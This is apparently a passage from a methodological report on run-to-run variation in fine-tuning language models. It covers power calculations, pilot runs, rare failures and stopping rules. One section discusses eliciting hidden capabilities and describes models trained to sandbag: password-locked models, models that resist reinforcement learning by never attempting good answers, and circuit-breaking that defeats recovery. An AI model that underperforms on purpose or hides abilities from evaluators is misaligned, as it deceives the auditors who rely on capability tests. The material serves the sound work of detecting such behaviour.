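A single change in how the model labelled statements may explain nearly all of the low score. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. With one new seed, mentioned in the previous section, a model stopped recognising most true statements. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that it had moved to answering "unknown", and they attribute the variation in the logic scores to this kind of shift. The model's score fell by 67.4 points on one of three kinds of statement in one of three subjects, which lowers the overall average by 7.5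 points, the difference between 76.2% and 68.7%.

Some other properties of the same three models differed little. All three reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. The language result is weak evidence of stability, because all three models were at the maximum. The lengths are better evidence, because fine-tuning shortened the reasoning from about 1,010 words, a change many times larger than the variation between seeds. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%, so behaviour is not always steadier than accuracy.

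Several studies found much smaller variation. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using three training methods with five seeds each. Across seeds, average accuracy on seven tests had a standard deviation of 0.7 or 0.8 points, depending on the method. Their new method averaged 42.8%, compared with 40.4% for an older reinforcement learning method. The standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points, so the 2.4-point gain is much larger than the noise.

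Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) found even less variation in *On-Policy Self-Training*. They trained Gemma 4 E2B, a model of about 2 billion parameters, on problems it had written. The training moved the model's predictions towards those of a copy that also received a worked answer. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points on any test and 0.3 to 0.4 points on the average of the tests. The average gains were 7.3 points when the model answered directly and 4.6 points when it reasoned first.

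The table lists these measurements and Jordan's two BERT experiments from the previous section. Standard deviations (SD) are in percentage points unless the row gives another unit.

| Kind of outcome | Study | Model | Training | What the study measured | Runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fraser and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Supervised | Unsafe requests fulfilled | 5 | 73% to 82% in the widest group |
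| Safety | Schreiber and Goldstein | 11 open models, 4 to 671 billion | Supervised | Alignment gap between secure-code and insecure-code versions | 2 per model | SD about 0.5 on a 10-point scale |
| Capability | Bui and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 355 million | Supervised | Scores on 13 language tasks | 5 per task | SD 0.07 to 18.2 |
| Capability | Jordan | BERT, two sizes | Supervised | Accuracy in judging paraphrases | 1,000 per size | SD 0.80 (smaller), 2.24 (larger) |
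| Capability | Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Supervised | Accuracy on Greek questions | 3 | SD 4.4 |
| Capability | Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Supervised | Average accuracy on seven tests | 5 | SD 0.7 |
| Capability | Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Reinforcement learning, two methods | Average accuracy on seven tests | 5 per method | SD 0.8 for each |
| Capability | Sick and colleagues | Gemma 4 E2B, about 2 billion | Self-distillation | Average accuracy on three or four tests | 3 | SD 0.3 to 0.4 |

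The safety rows do not show that safety scores vary more than capability scores. One gives only a selected range, and the other uses a different scale and measures a gap between two models. Researchers would have to score the same retrained models on both kinds of test to settle the question.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers. Reinforcement learning might vary more between runs because sampling answers during training adds randomness.

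Ma and colleagues make the only direct comparison between supervised training and reinforcement learning in the table. Their two reinforcement learning methods had standard deviations of 0.8 points, and Thinker, the method they describe as supervised, had 0.7. They take this as consistent with supervised training being more stable. But five runs are too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8, since estimates from five runs each would often differ by more than that even if both kinds of training had the same true σ. Thinker also used training examples produced with a much larger model, and elsewhere they describe its supervised stage as coming before reinforcement learning.

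Comparisons between studies do not show which kind of training varies more either. The supervised results in the table range from 0.07 to 18.2 points. The examples in the opening section also vary widely, from a σ of about a third of a point on image questions to success rates between 0.00 and 0.86 for a software agent. The task and test evidently matter more than the kind of training, so a team should not assume a larger or smaller σ just because it uses reinforcement learning.

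### What seems to make runs differ

The evidence that small training sets cause variation between runs is mixed, though researchers often give this explanation. The failed runs that Dodge and colleagues saw on small datasets support it, but the evidence from later studies is weak. Across their 13 tasks, Bui and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between training set size and variation between runs, which could easily arise by chance with so few tasks. Size also cannot explain why RTE gave such different results in the two collections. Sick and colleagues found little variation in their main setting, even though they used only about 2,000 training problems (seven rounds of 285). None of these studies isolated the effect of size by training one model on larger and smaller samples of the same data, with several seeds for each.

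There is better evidence that small tests make scores vary more, though they don't make the models themselves differ more. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the standard deviation of scores was 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test of 125 questions and 0.7 to 0.9 points on one of 14,267. Independent chance on each question could produce up to about 4.4 points on the small test, more than all the observed variation, but only 0.4 points on the large one. That leaves about 0.6 to 0.8 points of training noise on the large test, which a team using only the small test could not have separated from evaluation noise.

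Thresholds can turn a small difference between runs into a different conclusion. If one experiment has a probability p of finding a significant effect, two experiments with different seeds disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). They disagree half the time at 50% power and about a third of the time at 80%. The three changed verdicts fit this explanation, though Schreiber and Goldstein did not test it by moving the significance threshold. When they replaced the average alignment score with the share of answers scoring below 3, all 23 verdicts stayed the same.

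Thresholds inside the scoring can have a similar effect. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned if an AI judge gave it less than 30 points out of 100. The judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a continuous measure, the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigned to a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question. A team that keeps the underlying scores can check whether two runs really differ or only fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

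Runs may also differ more in behaviour that the training data leave undetermined. If thousands of examples show the model reasoning in Greek, it has to learn to do so in every run. Examples of insecure code show little about how the model should describe its plans for people who betray it, so different runs can reproduce the code equally well but describe those plans differently. The instructions that Fraser and colleagues used contained no safety questions, so the model's refusals could also drift.

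This explanation is plausible but largely untested. The closest evidence is Jordan's finding, described in the previous section, that image classifiers trained on photographs differed much more on sketches than on photographs. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, which overlaps with test questions about safety and harm. All 12 became misaligned, compared with 28% of the model and seed combinations trained on insecure code. But the medical data also had a stronger effect, which would make the verdicts more consistent even if σ were unchanged. A direct test would be to add varying numbers of safety examples to the training data, retrain with several seeds each time, and check whether σ falls.

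Two other explanations are possible. The Greek reasoning model is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each word through only a few of its parts, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this routing may amplify the effect of the seed. Sick and colleagues evaluated a running average of the model's weights, which smooths out the effects of the last training examples. The averaged model was 1.8 points more accurate on one test than the model with the final weights. Averaging may also have made their runs more alike, but they did not compare the variation with and without it.

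### How uncertain these estimates are

A standard deviation estimated from three runs may be several times too small. If scores are normally distributed, multiplying the measured standard deviation by the two factors in this table gives the ends of the 95% interval for the true σ.

| Runs | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
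| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the interval for the true σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. When σ is estimated from five runs, the true value could be 2.9 times the estimate. The comparison would then need about eight times as many runs as planned, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ.

Researchers can narrow the interval by combining groups of runs that plausibly have the same σ. The three methods of Ma and colleagues together give a σ of about 0.77 points, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.27. This calculation compares each run with the average for its own method, so differences between methods do not inflate the estimate. But combining a stable method with an unstable one tends to overstate σ for the stable method and understate it for the unstable one.

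The bell curve is a doubtful assumption when some runs fail. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that their scores, two near 76% and one near 69%, look more like an occasional failure than even scatter. If each run has a one in five chance of failing, a team that does three runs will see no failures about half the time, and will measure a small σ that doesn't reflect the risk of failure. With five runs, this will still happen about a third of the time. Researchers should therefore publish each run's score along with the standard deviation.

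The published range is also a poor guide to what is typical, because the values in it are not a random sample. Ma and colleagues and Sick and colleagues retrained their models to show that their gains were reliable, and authors with that aim have less reason to publish a large spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the size of their variation a central finding, and might have given it less space if different seeds had produced similar results.

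The choice of σ can decide whether a result is convincing. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents chose the training data for a 4-billion-parameter model. One experiment kept the agent's model fixed and changed only its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. With one run for each of three harnesses, the trained models gained 4.3, 2.6 and 0.2 points on average. If σ is 0.8 points, the difference between the best and worst harness is more than three times its standard error of 1.1 points. If σ is 4.4 points, the standard error is 6.2 points and the difference could easily be luck. The agent may also choose different data each time, so estimating σ for this experiment requires repeating the whole process, including the agent's search for data.

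## Repeated runs when eliciting hidden capabilities or dispositions

Elicitation means prompting or training a model to bring out a capability or disposition it already has. Developers rely on it when they test a model for dangerous skills, since a low score is reassuring only if the model could not have done better. A model may also score low because it misread the task, refused it, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Elicitation results vary between runs, as other fine-tuning results do. Reporting the best of several runs would be misleading in most comparisons of training methods, but it is sometimes appropriate for elicitation.

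Prompting takes the fewest resources and changes only the model's input, for instance by adding solved examples. Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations of the task done well. If nobody can supply them but someone can tell good answers from bad ones, reinforcement learning is an alternative.

### Models with a known ceiling

With an ordinary model, researchers can't tell how much ability their elicitation missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the ceiling, and the test of an elicitation method is how close it gets to that ceiling without the password. Researchers often report the result as the share of the gap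 recovered:

(score after elicitation − locked score)/(score with password − locked score).

If a locked model scores 10%, scores 90% with the password and reaches 70% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases, but they judged it somewhat less reliable. It failed on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were then almost no correct solutions to reward. They used three seeds, but they judged reliability by how much the result depended on this starting point, so their judgment does not show that reinforcement learning varies more from seed to seed than training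 on demonstrations does.

Password-locked abilities may be easier to recover than abilities hidden in other ways. In a toy task, unlocking models trained with the password lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it through later fine-tuning.

### The best run or the average run

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a particular model can do something dangerous. If four elicitation runs fail and the fifth succeeds, the model can do it, so the auditor should use the best run's score. Another run can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged. But part of that score may be luck with the test items, so the auditor should retest the model from the best run on new items.

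*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) gives an example of how much of a hidden capability a single run can miss. Its method, grafting, leaves the model's weights unchanged and sets one coordinate of the model's internal activity, at a few layers, to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. On password-locked models with 14 billion parameters, five seeds recovered 8, 10, 67, 98 and 101% of the performance gap. One run picked at random from these five recovers 57% on average, compared with 84% for the best of two and 97% for the best of three.

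Le and colleagues attribute the low results to the layer-selection step, which chose too few layers on some seeds. In another of their experiments, with a model of the same size and the number of edits fixed at five, three seeds averaged 98%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Someone planning from those three runs would have thought one run was enough.

A series of failed runs is weaker evidence against an elicitation method than it looks. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Five failures in five runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a method that works up to 45% of the time. After ten failures in ten runs, the upper limit is still 26%.

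Comparing best runs is the wrong way to decide which elicitation method is better. The table shows two hypothetical methods that both recover 60% of the gap on average. Their scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points for the steady method and 16 points for the erratic one.

| Runs of each method | Expected best, steady method | Expected best, erratic method |
|---|---|---|
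| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 63% | 74% |
| 5 | 65% | 79% |
| 10 | 66% | 85% |

With five runs each, the erratic method appears to be 14 points better, and it would still appear better if its true average were 50%. Unequal numbers of runs add another bias. Going from three runs to ten raises the erratic method's best score by 11 points, even though the method hasn't changed.

For example, Le and colleagues compared fine-tuning with "deactivation", which sets the same internal coordinate to zero, on another set of 14-billion-parameter models. Over three seeds, fine-tuning recovered 100% of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and deactivation recovered 61%, with a standard deviation of 43 points. Given that average and spread, at least one deactivation run must have recovered 85% or more. Comparing only the best runs would therefore have cut the 39-point difference between the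 methods by more than half.

An auditor who plans to do five runs and keep the best may reasonably prefer an erratic method. To compare two methods for that purpose, researchers should estimate the expected best of five for each, which takes many more than five runs per method. For most other purposes, they should compare averages and also report how many runs fell below a threshold they chose in advance. The failure rate needs an error bar too. Two of the five grafting runs recovered 10% or less, and the Wilson interval for a failure rate of two in five extends from 12% to 77%.

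### Failures that every run shares

More seeds help only when chance caused the failure. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries, so if a model never attempts a good answer, every run fails in the same way. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained models to avoid good answers on chosen tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations quickly recovered their skills.

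The hidden ability was harder to recover when Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Grafting averaged −11% over four seeds, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since it answered almost as well as before when given the password. An auditor without the password could have repeated either method many times and wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill.

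Trying a different method can reveal what repeating the same one misses. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. At first, the second team relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, and classified only one of five models correctly. Later, training on a single demonstration sharply raised one model's score and exposed an underperformer the team had missed. Other kinds of training, such as training the model not to refuse, didn't work, and the team still classified only two of five correctly. An auditor who can do ten runs should probably divide them among several methods before adding seeds to any one.

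The choice of score also matters, because picking the best run can favour runs that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model released by other researchers. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they put the genuine recovery at 35%.

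### What each repeat has to include

An auditor studying one model should keep that model fixed and repeat the elicitation. A researcher who claims that a method works on locked models in general also has to vary the locked models. Le and colleagues seem to have done this, since the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy differed from seed to seed. Results can differ greatly between locked models. When they used reinforcement learning to make models underperform in free-form answers, grafting succeeded on one of four seeds.

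Some elicitation papers repeat only the controls. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off selected attention heads, which are small model components, in language models instructed to answer wrongly. They compared the result with 20 random choices of heads for each type of control. Their selection recovered more capability than the average for every type of control, on all four models and with four ways of grouping the heads. But the error bars on their own method come from resampling the test questions, so they do not show whether the method would pick equally useful heads from a different set of questions. Beating the average of 20 random choices is also weaker evidence than beating nearly all of them.

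The problem is greatest when elicitation is the last stage of a long pipeline. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied whether training a model on documents about a set of values gives it those values. They continued a model's pretraining on documents about AI dispatchers that assign crews to trading ships. In one version the dispatchers follow a charter of fairness rules, and in another they maximise profit. A control model was trained on unrelated text. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, followed by elicitation fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The test used assignments in which the two favoured different crews.

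Most of Baines and colleagues' results come from one run per condition, because repeating the midtraining would have cost too much. In one setting, they repeated the elicitation fine-tuning, producing five sets of models from the same midtrained 12-billion-parameter models. They chart the results but give no standard deviation in the text. Anthropic reported standard errors over four training seeds in its 2026 work on a similar method, Model Spec midtraining.

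Even a precise figure from those five repeats would cover only part of the training noise. All five share whatever luck went into the midtraining, including the order of the documents. If a team midtrains P parent models and fine-tunes each one R times, the training noise in the average score has a variance of

σ_parent²/P + σ_last²/(P × R),

where σ_parent is the standard deviation due to the earlier stages and σ_last the one due to the last stage. As with implementations, extra runs from one parent leave the first term unchanged. Suppose σ_parent is 5 points and σ_last is 3. Five fine-tuning runs from one parent would suggest a standard error of 1.3 points (3/√5), but the true figure is 5.2. Five complete runs of the pipeline would bring it down to 2.6. Repeating only the last stage is enough if the claim concerns one midtrained model. It is not enough for a claim that midtraining works.

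The control models roughly show how much results vary across the whole pipeline. Baines and colleagues trained four controls at each of two model sizes, varying how much unrelated text each control read. After the same ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter controls followed the charter in 21, 29, 18 and 22% of test decisions, in order of increasing text. The 27-billion-parameter controls followed it in 40, 32, 26 and 43%. The standard deviations are 4.7 and 7.7 points, whereas evaluation noise alone would produce only about 1 point with 3,000 decisions per model. The amount of text may have had some effect, but neither series shows a steady trend.

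The paper's largest effects are far outside this range. With the most midtraining, the smaller model followed the charter in 65% of decisions, compared with 22% for its control. In a model with about 110 billion parameters, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. A single run of each condition is reasonable evidence for effects of this size.

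Some smaller effects are less certain. With the least midtraining, the 27-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 48% of decisions and its control did so in 40%. If σ is 7.7 points, that 8-point gain has a standard error of about 11 points. When Baines and colleagues removed all worked examples from the charter documents given to the 12-billion-parameter model, it followed the charter in 37% of decisions, compared with 22% for the control. They describe this as still some effect. The 15-point gain has a standard error of 6.6 points, but a σ estimated from only four models is so uncertain that a gain would have to be about 21 points to be significant.

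A team that can't afford many complete runs can use the budget rule given earlier for implementations, with midtrained parents in place of programs. If one parent costs 25 times as much as one elicitation run, σ_parent is 5 points, and σ_last is 3 points, the rule gives three elicitation runs per parent. The rest of the budget should go into more parents.

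## Calculate the number of runs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, the seed-to-seed standard deviation and the error rates the team will accept. Medical researchers use the same calculation to decide how many patients to enrol in a trial. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula for comparing two groups, which works equally well for training runs.

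### The two-arm formula

Suppose a comparison has two arms, each consisting of n runs of one method, with the same standard deviation σ in both. Each arm's average has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The false-positive rate a team accepts determines how large a measured difference must be to count as significant. If the methods are equally good, the measured difference follows a bell curve around zero and falls more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, 5% of the time. A team that accepts a 5% false-positive rate therefore calls a difference significant when it is larger than 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

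Power determines how far the true effect has to lie beyond that threshold. If the true effect is δ, measured differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold, so

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_α + z_power)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²,

where z_α is 1.96 and z_power is 0.84. For 90% power, z_power is 1.28 and the 15.7 becomes 21. The opening section's figures from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 11 and 40 runs, match the formula at 90% power. At 80% it gives 8 and 30. A team that tests many ideas also needs a stricter false-positive rate, which raises z_α and so the number of runs.

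This formula treats σ as known, but a team usually has to estimate it from the same few runs. The t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, allows for this by requiring a larger gap when there are few runs. With four runs per arm, the threshold is 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96. For an effect of 2σ, the formula gives four runs per arm, but a t-test with that many runs has only 66% power. Five per arm fall just short of 80%, so the team needs six per arm.

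*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends the exact t-test calculation when a group has fewer than about 30 members. Free software such as G*Power can do this calculation.

| Effect | Effect if σ is 5 points | Runs per arm, formula, 80% power | Runs per arm, t-test, 80% power | Runs per arm, t-test, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 15 points | 2 | 4 | 4 |
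| 2σ | 10 points | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1σ | 5 points | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| 0.6σ | 3 points | 44 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.4σ | 2 points | 99 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.2σ | 1 point | 393 | 394 | 527 |

A σ of 5 points is realistic for some kinds of training. Verma measured about this much when training language models with reinforcement learning, and calculated the same 16, 44 and 99 runs for gains of 5, 3 and 2 points. Many published gains are about 2 points, but Verma notes that almost nobody trains a hundred models to confirm a gain. Three runs per arm, a common choice, would detect even a 5-point gain only about 16% of the time.

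### Choosing the effect

The δ in the formula should be the smallest improvement that would change a decision. Hickey and colleagues stress that a statistician can't supply this number, because it depends on how the result will be used. If a new safety method doubles the cost of training, a company might adopt it only if it prevents at least 3 harmful answers per 100 requests. The company should then set δ to 3 percentage points, even if it hopes for an improvement of 6.

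Basing the calculation on the difference seen in a small first experiment is riskier. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) did this in *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial that helped bring the calculation to reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of an algorithm to make a simulated robot run, five times each. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs per version had a 49% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and that ten would have about an 80% chance. With ten runs each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

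Planning the number of runs around the effect seen in a first experiment is risky, even though it worked in the example. Teams tend to follow up ideas that looked good in a first experiment, and some of those looked good by luck. In the opening example, the first pair of runs showed an apparent gain of 6 points. With a σ of 3 points, a team planning for that effect would make six runs per arm, but it would need 37 per arm if the true gain were 2 points.

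Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible effects before the experiment. They warn against calculating it afterwards from the observed effect, because this gives no information beyond the p-value. Their 2020 survey concerned the number of test items and human raters in language technology experiments, so it doesn't show how many training runs those experiments needed. But it found the same habit of running experiments first and considering power later or never. They estimated that only 46% of the published accuracy comparisons they examined had adequate power.

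Colas and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. This lowers the constant in the formula from 15.7 to 12.4. For their robot example, a two-sided test would need about 13 runs per arm instead of ten. An alignment team should usually do the extra runs, since it also needs to know if a new method makes the model less safe.

### A pilot gives only a rough σ

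A team without a good estimate of σ can make a few pilot runs, but the resulting estimate will be rough. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true σ runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured value, and with five, from 0.60 to 2.9 times. The number of runs needed is even more uncertain because it depends on σ².

If a pilot gives a σ of 5 points and the team wants to detect an effect of 5 points, the formula gives 16 runs per arm. The true requirement could be anywhere from 5 to about 620 if the pilot had three runs, or from 6 to about 130 if it had five.

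Colas and colleagues worked through a less extreme case, with an effect of 0.9σ. A team that knew σ would choose 17 runs per arm. If a five-run pilot underestimated σ by 40%, as can easily happen, the team would choose seven runs per arm and detect the effect a little less than half the time. Estimates of σ were also unstable in their own robot runs. The standard deviations of the two versions were 1,341 and 990 in the pilot, but 1,086 and 1,454 with ten runs each, so the second version now appeared more variable than the first.

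They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final experiment larger than the calculation requires. Few teams that fine-tune large models can afford a pilot of that size. A cheaper option is to pool the variation within both arms, as in the earlier calculation from the runs of Ma and colleagues. The pooled variance is the sum of each run's squared distance from its arm's average, divided by the number of runs minus the number of arms. In the ten-run example from the opening section, that is 72/8 = 9, so σ is still 3 points, but the estimate now uses all ten runs.

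The team can then plan with a cautious σ. The multipliers below give the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval, so if scores follow a bell curve, a σ chosen this way will be at least as large as the true σ in 80% of pilots.

| Pilot | Multiply σ by | Multiply the number of runs by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of one arm | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 runs of one arm, or 3 of each | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 runs of each arm | 1.3 | 1.7 |
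| 10 runs of each arm | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For the ten-run example, the cautious σ is about 4 points. The team would need 63 runs per arm to detect a 2-point gain, compared with 37 if it used the pilot's σ. For a 6-point gain, the difference is only two runs per arm, eight instead of six.

Leaving the pilot runs out of the final comparison is safest. If the team continues because the pilot's difference looked promising and then counts those runs again, the result is more likely to be significant by chance.

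A pilot also has to estimate σ from separate runs, scored on the outcome that the team plans to compare. Verma points out that the change in score between saved versions of one run doesn't measure how much separate runs differ, so it can't go into the formula. Runs that agree closely on one test may differ widely on another, so the team can't take σ from a different test.

### How the outcome changes the answer

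In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech transcription model with six different seeds and measured whether it made more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. On recordings similar to the training data, the six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 percentage points. A team that tested only on the first kind of recording would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

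They then calculated how many runs per configuration would detect a difference of 0.5 in several fairness measures, with 80% power.

| Groups compared | Fairness measure | σ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Gap between worst and best group's error rates, divided by the overall rate | 0.108 | 1 |
| Gender | Worst group's error rate divided by best group's | 0.193 | 3 |
| Ethnicity | Worst group's error rate divided by best group's | 0.278 | 5 |
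| Accent | Worst group's error rate divided by best group's | 1.219 | 94 |

Choosing the measure at the top won't necessarily save runs, even though the counts range from 1 to 94, because a change of 0.5 may not represent the same improvement in every measure. In the first measure, it is a change of half the overall error rate, while in a ratio of error rates it may be larger or smaller in practice. To choose fairly between two measures, a team should compare how far the same real improvement would move each one, relative to its σ.

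The small numbers are also too low, because Ginjala and colleagues used the formula without the t-test correction. A t-test can't compare one run with one run, and with the correction, the first row needs three runs. The large numbers are very uncertain because σ was estimated from six runs. For accent, the 95% interval for the number of runs needed is about 40 to 560. Ginjala and colleagues call the figures accurate only to an order of magnitude, and interpret 94 to mean more runs than anyone will train.

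The required number of runs doesn't transfer to other training data either. When they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the ethnicity ratio needed only one run instead of five. They conclude that researchers have to estimate σ again for each training setup.

They also give a simple rule for comparing two single runs when σ is known. Retraining would normally produce a gap of up to 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, so a real improvement has to exceed that to be distinguishable. With a σ of 5 points, the threshold is almost 14 points.

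### Rare failures need their own count

A few failed runs can make σ much larger. Suppose a method's scores normally have a standard deviation of 1 point, but one run in ten fails and scores 8 points worse. The variance is then 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 8² = 6.76, and σ is 2.6 points. If this is true of both arms, the formula gives 27 runs per arm for a 2-point effect, compared with four if no runs failed. A five-run pilot would contain no failures 59% of the time, so the team would probably plan far too few runs.

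The formula is only approximate here, since such scores don't follow a bell curve. Card and colleagues describe a simulation that doesn't assume one. The team writes a program that generates n invented scores for each arm, including the occasional failures, with the true difference between arms set to the size the team wants to detect. The program then applies the planned test and records whether the result is significant. After thousands of repetitions, the share of significant results in the right direction is the power. The team raises n until the power reaches 80%.

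The average may be the wrong outcome to measure if failures are dangerous. A safety method that lowers the rate of harmful answers by 3 points on average but occasionally produces a model that refuses nothing may be worse than the old method. The team should define such a failure in advance, for example as a model that carries out more than half of harmful requests, and count the runs that produce one.

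Often that count will be zero. The earlier calculation for a series of failed elicitation runs then works in reverse. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the highest failure rate p that is compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Approximation, 3/n |
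|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

The approximation is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples of more than 30, and the table shows why. With fewer runs, the exact formula is just as easy to use.

To show that fewer than 5% of runs fail, a team needs 59 runs with no failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs.

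*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also discusses how thoroughly researchers looked for harms they didn't find. Similarly, a training run should count as clean only if its test would have revealed the failure. If 59 models each pass a test of ten mild requests, that doesn't show that the method rarely produces a dangerous model.

Comparing two failure rates takes even more runs. A team would need 76 runs per arm to detect a drop in failure rate from 20% to 5%, according to the formula that Hickey and colleagues give for proportions. The team will usually do better to find out what goes wrong in the failed runs, fix the cause, and then compare the methods on an outcome that varies less.

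### Looking at results before the end

Training runs usually finish a few at a time, so a team can check the results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear. Doing this without a plan raises the false-positive rate. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability that at least one of several tests is significant at the 5% level when the two treatments are equally good.

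| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The false-positive rate keeps rising because each additional test can produce a significant result by chance. With an unlimited budget, a team that adds two seeds whenever the p-value is above 0.05 and stops as soon as it falls below would eventually find a significant difference between two identical methods.

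Planned looks avoid this by using stricter thresholds. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the usual choices for five equally spaced looks. Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at any look. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last look. It suits most training comparisons because the earliest runs give the least reliable estimates and the final test loses little power.

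Planning an early look at the results adds few runs. In simulated website experiments with one early look, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that O'Brien–Fleming thresholds increased the maximum sample by less than 4%. For a comparison with 17 runs per arm, that is at most one more run per arm.

A team can also plan to stop when success has become unlikely. Ciolino and colleagues explain that this doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because it removes chances to declare success. It lowers power, though, since some comparisons that start poorly would have succeeded if continued. A common rule is to stop when the probability of a significant final result drops below 10% or 20%.

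The standard thresholds assume larger samples than most training comparisons have. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure designed for training runs, in which the team trains each method a few times, tests the difference, and trains another batch if the result is unclear, up to a fixed number of batches. The test repeatedly shuffles the scores between the methods within each batch and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one, so it doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

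Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on existing scores from two algorithms for controlling simulated robots. With batches of four runs and at most five batches, it had 82% power and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 to reach 80% power on the same data. The saving is modest, and a team still needs enough compute for all 20 runs in case the early results are unclear. In their other experiments, comparisons that found no difference used the maximum number of runs.

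AdaStop often misses real differences when batches are very small. With two batches of two runs, it detected the robot difference only 0.5% of the time, because so few runs can be shuffled in only a few ways. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum at 30 or more runs per method. AdaStop can also produce false positives when one method has rare extreme results. In a simulation where the methods had equal true averages but one scored unusually high in about one run in ten, the false-positive rate reached 20% in the worst case.

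A team that stops early because it measured a large difference should expect the true effect to be smaller than that measurement, since results that overestimate the effect by chance are most likely to cross the stopping threshold.

### When the number is out of reach

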